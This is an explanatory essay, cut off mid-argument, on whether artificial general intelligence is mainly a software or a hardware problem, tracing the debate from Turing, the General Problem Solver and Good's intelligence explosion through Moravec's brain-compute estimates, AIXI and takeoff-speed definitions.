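# Is artificial general intelligence mainly a software problem, and could widely deployed software become superintelligent?

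## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess. Definitions differ on how well it must do that work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks and reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems far above that level. One view, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1950, holds that computers are fast enough for AGI, or soon will be, and that the main difficulty is writing the right program. A more ambitious version adds that such a program, once it runs on many machines, could gradually improve until it is somewhat better than people at most things.

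The claim has three parts. The software claim is that programming methods, not hardware, are the binding constraint on progress toward AGI, meaning the input whose shortage limits that progress. The deployment claim is that general-purpose problem-solving software running on many machines could improve through feedback until it modestly surpasses humans. The gradualness claim is that this would happen in small steps over a long time. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

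In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the writer William Hertling (2014) described a gradual path to widely deployed AGI that doesn't rely on the claim that AGI is mainly a software problem. He imagined a first AGI that needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same program needs about 100 machines ten years later and a single machine ten years after that. One AGI can therefore become many without anyone finding a better algorithm. Self-improvement plays only a small part in this scenario because hardware limits how fast the AGI can test ideas. If it has 1,000 ideas and each takes 12 hours to test on the full set of machines, one round of improvements takes 1.4 years.

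Suppose the world's data centres could already run an AGI many times over and only a single idea were missing. The software claim would then be true in its strongest form, but the gradualness claim would be hard to defend, because AGI could run at scale as soon as someone found the idea. Such a surplus of computing power is usually called a hardware overhang. The essayist Brian Tomasik, who expects a gradual path, replies in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that no single advance in AI has so far brought an astronomical improvement over what came before. But he also reports that a friend's remark that computing power severely limits human-level minds first moved him toward gradualness. So one of the better-known arguments for a gradual path starts by doubting the software claim.

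The deployment claim can also fail on its own. According to Genewein and colleagues, the current way of building AI produces models with frozen parameters, meaning that the numbers that determine a model's behaviour stop changing before customers get it. Researchers could slowly raise such models to human level through better methods, and progress could then level off. In that case, software would have been the constraint and the path would have been gradual, but the millions of running copies would have learned nothing from their work and never passed human ability.

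### Hardware, compute, software and data

Hardware is the physical machinery, mainly chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is the amount of calculation that hardware performs. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

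Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs the finished model and also adds to its ability, since "reasoning" systems give better answers when they work through more intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues report that most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to research and development, not to serving customers. The deployment claim depends heavily on inference compute, because every deployed copy needs it to run. Experiment compute complicates the software claim, because developers need hardware to test ideas for better software.

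Software covers the algorithms (such as the transformer, the network design behind most current models), the training methods, and the programs around a finished model, called scaffolding, which let it plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. In deep learning, the method behind current systems, people write a program that adjusts a vast set of numerical weights until the model does well on its training examples, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. The trained model is also software, since anyone with the file can copy it perfectly and run it on any sufficiently powerful computer. Someone who calls AI "just software" may be describing the trained model correctly while misjudging what it takes to produce one.

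Data doesn't fit clearly under either software or hardware. Bengio and colleagues list it as a separate input alongside compute and algorithms. The research group Epoch AI counts it as software, using "better software" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* to mean better algorithms or better data. Tomasik ties it more closely to hardware, because only someone with the machines to process more data can benefit from it. Synthetic data, which models generate to train other models, strengthens his point because generating it requires inference compute.

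The answer depends heavily on whether data counts as software. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly interacted, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44. The gain from software is therefore about 44-fold if data is included and 3.7-fold if it isn't. These models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big ones. Most published figures for "algorithmic" progress include the gains from data, because they compare the compute that went into a model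 with its score, without separating the causes of improvement.

### Effective compute, and why shares need logarithms

To compare hardware with software at all, researchers convert software into units of compute. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches an old one on a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3, and a laboratory that spends 10^25 FLOP on the new method gets what the old one would have delivered for 3 × 10^25. Hence the identity

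effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Genewein and colleagues give round numbers for the yearly growth of effective compute. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in chips about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. Together, these make effective compute grow about 11 times a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25).

Subtraction gives no stable answer for software's share of this growth, because the result depends on which factor is added first. If the total starts at 1 and hardware is added first, physical compute raises it to 3.75 and better algorithms then raise it to 11.25, so software seems to account for 73 percent of the rise. If algorithms are added first, they raise the total from 1 to 3, and software's share is only 20 percent. Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, so the order does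 not matter. In base 10, the three factors become 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48, so better chips supply about 17 percent of the growth, more spending 38 percent and algorithms 45 percent. Logarithms may also be closer to what people mean by progress, since ability often seems to rise by roughly equal steps for each equal multiplication of compute.

Most of the growth in physical compute comes from buying more chips, not from better chips, so "hardware" in these shares largely reflects spending. Whether software has the majority share depends on one disputed number. If the factor is 6 instead of 3, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* would suggest, the software share rises from 45 to 58 percent.

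The identity also treats its two factors as separate, but they are not fully separate. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with the amount of compute used. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Such a method has no single efficiency gain, and part of what looks like better software appears only because more hardware was used.

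### Two meanings of "mainly software"

"Progress is mainly a software matter" can mean that, over some period, better methods contributed more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. It can also mean that better ideas, but not more chips, would speed up progress from here. The first claim does not imply the second, because finding better methods itself takes hardware.

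In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but also that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to algorithmic progress, but notes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labour.

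A formula shows how far apart the two meanings can lie. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If labour doubles while compute stays fixed, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Ten times the labour yields about 3.5 times the progress. So even if software explained all of the past decade's gains, under this formula a laboratory short of chips would still struggle to go faster, however many capable people or programs it used. The exponents are a modelling choice, and the strict software claim amounts to saying that the exponent on compute is close to zero.

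Some models assume an answer to whether a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI through better software on fixed hardware, is possible. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress in a way that rules out such an explosion. Their forecast therefore cannot serve as evidence against one.

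### Superintelligence, and a low-level kind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*.

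Wide deployment leads most directly to the collective form of superintelligence, but copying a system is not enough to produce it. A million copies of a chess program can play a million games at once, but each copy wins no more often than the original. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. They leave open whether near-identical models can produce the gains that human organisations get from having different specialists.

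Bostrom's "vastly" and the DeepMind definition both set a much higher bar than the deployment claim requires. Under the DeepMind definition, a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two main categories, but they don't name it. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* offers one label for this middle ground, and "low-level superintelligence" is another, though neither has a settled meaning.

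A workable definition of a low-level superintelligence is a system, single or collective, that modestly outperforms the best human experts and organisations on most cognitive tasks. "Most" excludes a program that is superhuman at Go but useless at everything else, while allowing for occasional gaps in ability. Including organisations makes the test harder, because beating a chemical company's research division is harder than beating the best chemist. For a fair comparison, the experts and organisations must work without the AI being tested, since they could otherwise use it to match its performance.

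### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People who debate whether it would be gradual or sudden may mean any of three things.

Definitions of takeoff speed differ in the durations they use. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Two people who both expect a three-year takeoff could therefore disagree about whether to call it moderate or slow. The duration also depends on the endpoint. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure until AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. Low-level superintelligence arrives earlier, so using it as the endpoint gives a shorter takeoff for the same course of events.

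Continuity is about the size of the steps in AI progress. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, includes in its textbook a picture of a "slow continuous takeoff", where "slow" describes the speed of progress and "continuous" means that it has no sudden jumps. AI could double its abilities every week without a jump, or make no progress for ten years and then improve suddenly.

Takeoffs also differ in who leads them. Tomasik describes a hard takeoff as a single computer, or one set of computers, rapidly becoming superintelligent on its own, and a soft takeoff as a change that runs through society as a whole. He suggests that this difference may matter more than the number of years a takeoff lasts, because it affects whether a few developers or society at large will control the outcome. Wide deployment does not guarantee many leaders, since one company can own a model that runs on a hundred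 million machines.

A fully gradual takeoff takes years or longer, has no step much larger than the earlier ones, and leaves several projects close together in the lead. A sudden takeoff takes months or less, or gets most of its rise in capability from one jump, and probably leaves one project far ahead. A takeoff could also mix these features, in which case calling it simply "gradual" or "sudden" would be misleading.

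Feedback does not by itself make a takeoff sudden. Tomasik writes the simplest loop as dI/dt = kI, where I is the intelligence of AI systems and k is a constant, so smarter systems improve faster. Intelligence then grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time, which can be decades if k is small. The world economy uses its own output to grow in much this way without exploding. For a runaway, the percentage growth rate has to rise as I rises. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. Mathematically, it reaches infinity in a finite time, but in any finite system friction slows it long before that.

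## 1950 to 1973: intelligence as a matter of programming

The software claim is almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. With enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, any digital computer can mimic any other machine that moves in separate steps from one definite state to the next, so nobody has to design a special machine for thinking. Turing expected engineers to supply the storage and thought computers were probably fast enough already, so he concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

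Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He inclined to the lower end, supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, some 6,000 times fewer than 10^9, though he thought 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of the day. So even the original claim that intelligence was a matter of programming assumed a large improvement in hardware. Turing thought that this improvement would come anyway, while nobody yet knew how to write the program.

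His argument about speed is weaker. The computer parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he took this as a safety margin. But this compares only individual parts. A brain has billions of cells working at once, whereas the computers he described carried out one instruction at a time.

Turing also estimated the labour, based on his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly enough to fill the store if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Turing wanted a faster method.

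Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Evolution works in a similar way, but Turing expected the experimenter to be quicker, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, signals that make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. These signals carry very little information, at most one yes or no each, so he also wanted the machine to take orders in a symbolic language. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment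 to count as a success.

Programming the child machine would include teaching it as well as writing instructions. Most of the finished mind would come from the teaching, and Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine. Deep learning fits that description better than hand-written code does. Turing assumed the teaching would take about as much work as educating a human child. He gave no figure for the computation involved and didn't foresee that it would become enormous.

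### The General Problem Solver

Other researchers tried to write the general program directly, with very little learning in it. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the General Problem Solver (GPS) in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959). They had asked college students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic, and built GPS to approach the problems the same way.

GPS treats a problem as a set of states and operators. A state is a situation, such as a position in chess or a formula in algebra. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, and it may work only under certain conditions. GPS also needs a table that lists, for each kind of difference between two states, the operators that can change it, along with a ranking of the differences from most to least important. It then runs a procedure called means-ends analysis:

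1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick the most important difference. If there is none, stop.
2. Look up an operator that can reduce this difference.
3. If the operator can work on the current state, apply it and go back to step 1. If it can't, make its conditions a subgoal and run the whole procedure on that.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the procedure. Three discs are stacked by size on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the right-hand peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The states are the arrangements of discs, and the operators are the legal moves. A difference is a disc on the wrong peg, and differences involving larger discs rank higher.

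At the start, the most important difference from the goal is that the large disc is on the left peg. Moving it to the right peg would remove this difference, but the other two discs are on top of it, so GPS sets the subgoal of getting both onto the middle peg. The medium disc matters most for that subgoal, but it can't move to the middle until the small disc is on the right. Nothing blocks the small disc, so GPS moves it there first. It then makes the postponed moves, putting the medium disc on the middle peg, the small disc on top of it, and the large disc on the right peg. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place, and by the same reasoning GPS moves the small disc to the left, the medium disc to the right, and the small disc to the right. The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

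Newell and colleagues worked through a proof in logic that turns "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS needed 16 goals and subgoals and three applications of a rule. It tried one unhelpful rule but dropped it because using it would have meant removing a difference no easier than the original one. It used 33 goals to prove the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. It could also simplify algebraic expressions and, given a table of integrals, integrate fairly simple ones. Later versions solved a variety of puzzles.

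GPS was "general" in that its methods stayed the same from subject to subject, but people supplied everything else. For logic, they gave it twelve rules, six kinds of difference, a table connecting the two, and a ranking of the differences. Trigonometry needed a new list of nine operators, one of them a whole routine for simplifying expressions, and a more complicated test in place of the table. Newell and colleagues thought that GPS could easily work out the logic table for itself, but said that it would also have to learn tricks particular to each subject, such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines", which it couldn't yet do. Much of the skill in solving the Tower of Hanoi lies in knowing that large discs matter most, and a person gave GPS that knowledge.

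### The combinatorial explosion

GPS needed this help because the number of things to try grows so fast. Three choices from twelve logic rules make 12^3 = 1,728 possible sequences, and GPS got through its proof by trying four rules. In general, if there are b options at each step and the solution is d steps long, a blind search faces b^d paths. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. For a machine that checks a million paths a second, it looks like this:

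| Steps (d) | Paths with 10 options | Time | Paths with 3 options | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 243 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years | 3.5 × 10^9 | 58 minutes |

A computer a billion times faster would finish the 3.2-million-year search in 28 hours. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that computer arrives after about 45 years. But each further step multiplies the work by ten again, so at that rate of improvement the search gets only one step deeper every five years.

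One can equally blame the method. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, that discards seven of the ten options at each step without discarding the right one cuts the search to 58 minutes on the old machine. Planning can save even more. GPS could solve a simplified version of a problem first and use that solution as an outline for the real one. If the outline splits a 20-step problem into four stretches of five steps, there are only 400,000 paths to check, which takes less than half a second. Newell and colleagues expected planning to save "whole orders of magnitude", though they warned that a plan can turn out to be impossible to carry out, as the first plan in their own example did.

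The arithmetic alone can't show whether methods or machines were lacking, partly because improving either makes the other more valuable. Cutting the options at each step from ten to three shrinks the search by a factor of about 400 on a five-step problem and about 29 billion on a 20-step one. The heuristic is therefore an early example of a scale-dependent improvement, since it helps most on machines that can attempt long problems. It also makes faster machines more useful, because a tenfold speedup lets a machine search about two steps deeper with three options, but only one step deeper with ten.

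### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

In Britain, the combinatorial explosion became an argument against funding the field. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university research there, asked the Cambridge hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) described his opinion as that of "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He divided the subject into advanced automation, the study of the nervous system, and what he called "building robots", which was meant to connect the other two and included most attempts at general intelligence.

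He judged this middle category a failure. According to Wikipedia's *Lighthill report*, he argued that the explosion soon made general algorithms impractically slow, so programs needed detailed heuristics for each problem. Chess programs had only reached the level of good amateurs. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the nervous system would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the category in between. This reading is more pessimistic than the other two. If every problem needs its own heuristics, there may be no general program to find, however fast the machine. GPS partly supported his view, since each new subject had required more work from its developers.

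John McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He objected that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment, when researchers had known about it from the beginning and heuristics were meant to reduce it. He was right about the history, since Newell and colleagues had described problem-solving in 1959 as a battle against an exponentially growing space of possibilities. Lighthill had also complained that people had to put detailed knowledge into every successful program. McCarthy replied that nobody yet had a good general way to represent knowledge of the world in a computer, and that most researchers wanted to solve this before trying to make machines acquire knowledge by themselves.

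His diagnosis was therefore about software, and he did not ask for a faster computer anywhere in the review. He viewed chess the same way. He wrote that when a program blundered, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play, and that master-level play would probably have to wait until programmers could put general patterns of position into their programs. He had bet £250 that programs would do better than amateur level by 1978, and he lost the bet.

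McCarthy did concede that enthusiasm had led the inventors of some general schemes, including GPS, to publish predictions that failed, and he wished such people would express their hopes more cautiously. But he thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate in the end, and that prediction now looks more accurate than Lighthill's forecast.

Other researchers emphasized hardware. In *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence*, Conant (1972), at the Los Alamos laboratory, pointed to the rapid development of computers and proposed that people might build a high-level artificial intelligence within a few decades. Hans Moravec soon argued that the machines of the period were too weak.

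### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, had already considered what would follow if someone succeeded. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

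The argument moves rather quickly from surpassing "any man" to designing computers, which is the work of large organisations. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of a company of engineers. Assuming a slightly better machine, or several machines, easily closes this gap.

It is harder to show that designing a better machine would set off an explosion, because each improvement might be more difficult to find than the one before. In 1950 Turing had compared minds to atomic piles. He suggested that most minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in reply. If each idea leads to k further ideas and k is below 1, one idea produces 1/(1 − k) in total, counting itself. That is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and the total has no limit once k reaches 1. Turing left open whether a machine could be super-critical.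 When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed that machine design is super-critical and gave no separate argument for it. Later models of self-improvement are attempts to estimate the equivalent of k for machine design.

Good also needed a reason to think that anyone would get as far as ultraintelligence. One objection at the time was that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. He answered that if such a machine were possible, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. Good (1962) had made a similar argument three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with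 that of a baby Newton for a little more. In both versions, more intelligence comes from more equipment. Good also suggested that a machine too selfish to design its own replacement could improve itself by "becoming larger". His intelligence explosion therefore depends on adding hardware, and it gives little support to the idea that software could undergo such an explosion on fixed hardware.

In 1962 Good wrote that AI research was accelerating because of better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter". But he doubted that programming alone would be enough and thought the machine might need networks like those of the brain. By 1965 his main assumption was that it would. He expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate. But the human cortex has about five billion neurons, all able to work at once.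 If one neuron counts as one component, a computer that does one thing at a time would still be about 5,000 times too slow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be "ultraparallel", with a very large artificial neural net that learned from rewards and punishments. He allowed that a machine with reliable components might need far fewer operations than a brain. McCarthy thought it implausible that the kind of networks Good had in mind would learn much without some additional organisation.

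Good's 1962 essay also contains an early form of the deployment claim. He argued that machines that could communicate directly would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on slow speech, and that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined them sharing the work on hard problems, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978. In 1965 he wrote more cautiously that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, and he hoped that their successes by about 1980 would attract large grants.

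Good thought that a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a human being, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, and thought even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

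## 1976 to 2013: the case for hardware, and what follows if software comes last

While McCarthy looked for better ideas, Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at the same Stanford laboratory, decided the computers were not powerful enough. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) compared AI with flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and engineers can then refine the wings by experimenting on something that already flies. Moravec believed researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but were spending their time looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist.

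### Moravec's estimates

Moravec first estimated the missing computing power from vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its output as a million-pixel image, renewed ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges, so he assumed a thousand operations per image, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one. This made human vision 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast. He divided this by ten because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of the picture. A second calculation, based on how many different states a whole brain and a PDP-10 can pass through in a second, made the brain a few million times as powerful. He settled on an overall estimate of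 one million times.

The price of a given amount of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because processors were entering consumer goods, and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small machines, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. On that forecast, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by 1986, enough to match a person.

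The price of computing did not fall as fast as Moravec had forecast. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) records that one MIPS (a million instructions per second, slightly more than a PDP-10 delivered) still cost $1,000 in 1990. At that price, a million dollars bought about a thousandth of the computing power he had forecast for 1986.

His 1998 estimate started from the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

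1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, and multiplying his estimate of the retina's computing power by that factor gives 100 million MIPS. This is a hundred times what his 1976 figures implied. The computers available to individual AI programs had reached about 500 MIPS by 1998, so they had to become 200,000 times as powerful, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and about 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected cheap machines of the right power in the 2020s.

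The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest part of the arithmetic, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in a peer commentary on Moravec's paper that the retina is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. That would make Moravec's figure too large, although Sandberg wrote that it made the figure too small. Sandberg also got an estimate of 10 billion MIPS by counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec answered that volume was the better guide, since evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one big one, and that scaling up from the retina could give a figure that was either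 too high or too low.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

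These errors in estimating the brain matter less than one might expect, as long as hardware keeps improving exponentially. Sandberg's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, but with a doubling every 18 months, that moves the date by only 20 years.

The larger gap in the argument is between having the hardware and having the program. As historical evidence, Moravec said general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs stayed on machines of about 1 MIPS because money was short and the field had more groups to equip. After 1990 AI researchers' computers improved quickly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles along roads. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they looked limited by processing power.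 Researchers who thought knowledge was the bottleneck had chosen other fields, where faster computers might not help. Hanson also asked whether firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed up AI.

Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would get hardware of human power in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would get it in year 14, but he thought they were too few to do enough trial and error by then. He thus accepted that labour mattered, but still called computer power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. Later economic models of AI research include such a function.

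Ray Kurzweil brought this style of extrapolation to a much larger audience. According to doc.surf's *technological singularity*, his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set 2045 as the date of the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. Like Moravec's dates, Kurzweil's depends on software not lagging far behind hardware.

### The view that old computers were enough

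McCarthy read Moravec's essay within weeks and disagreed. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

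He argued that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If the method were known, somebody could run it slowly and show that it worked. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his vision research. A lack of speed therefore explains why a machine can't see in real time, but not why nobody could make one understand a single picture in two days.

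Three decades later his view had hardly changed. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if people knew how to program them. He argued that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand the mental mechanisms involved. His example was chess programs, which examined millions of positions where a grandmaster examines few.

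In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. This is a fair reply about real-time perception, but it doesn't address the point about the weekend.

McCarthy's position is hard to refute, because nobody can show that an efficient program for a 1977 computer doesn't exist. It is also closer to Moravec's than it seems, since McCarthy conceded in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in power. A program that would run on old machines may exist but be much harder to find than one that needs new machines.

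### What unlimited computing power would leave to do

A piece of theory shows how much of the missing program consists of ways to save computation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described an ideal agent called AIXI. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it knows nothing about. At each turn it would do the following:

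1. Consider every computer program that could be producing its observations. Each program is a hypothesis about the world.
2. Discard the programs that contradict what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program q the weight 2^(−length of q), with length in binary digits, so that a hypothesis loses half its weight for every extra digit.
4. Choose the plan p with the largest weighted total reward, Σ 2^(−length of q) × (reward that p earns in q), and take its first action.

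This is a complete, one-paragraph recipe for a general problem-solver. It covers prediction, games and learning from examples, with no knowledge of any particular subject. Under one formal definition, intelligence is average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is by definition the upper limit on this measure.

No computer can run AIXI, since there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Hutter therefore described a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and runs each for time t. Its computation time is of the order of t × 2^l, so it faces the same combinatorial explosion as a search through possible moves. A useful program would need far more than 100 binary digits, but there are already about 10^30 programs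 of exactly that length. A machine that ran 10^18 of them every second, for a single step each, would take about 40,000 years to get through them all.

So the general program McCarthy wanted exists in one sense, because someone has written down a general method. Researchers still lack one that gets acceptable results with a feasible amount of calculation. On this view, most of the software problem is how to make do with less hardware. It is then odd to ask whether intelligence is a matter of software or hardware without saying how much hardware the software may use.

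Hutter warned that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not AI, because people would still have to work out how to define problems such as driving a car or surviving in nature. He offered AIXI partly as a definition. More hardware also wouldn't settle the choice of weights in step 3, which depend on the language in which the programs are written. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites proofs that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen, although adding deliberate exploration can fix this.

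### If software is the last piece to arrive

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument from Moravec and others that cheap hardware will surpass the human brain within several decades, that the software will probably follow within two more, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg explained why one might doubt that software would follow that soon. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that the cause was serial bottlenecks, work that has to happen in sequence. Good ideas are rare, an experiment has to finish before the next can build on it, and 10,000 people working for one year will probably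 achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

Their argument about speed has four steps:

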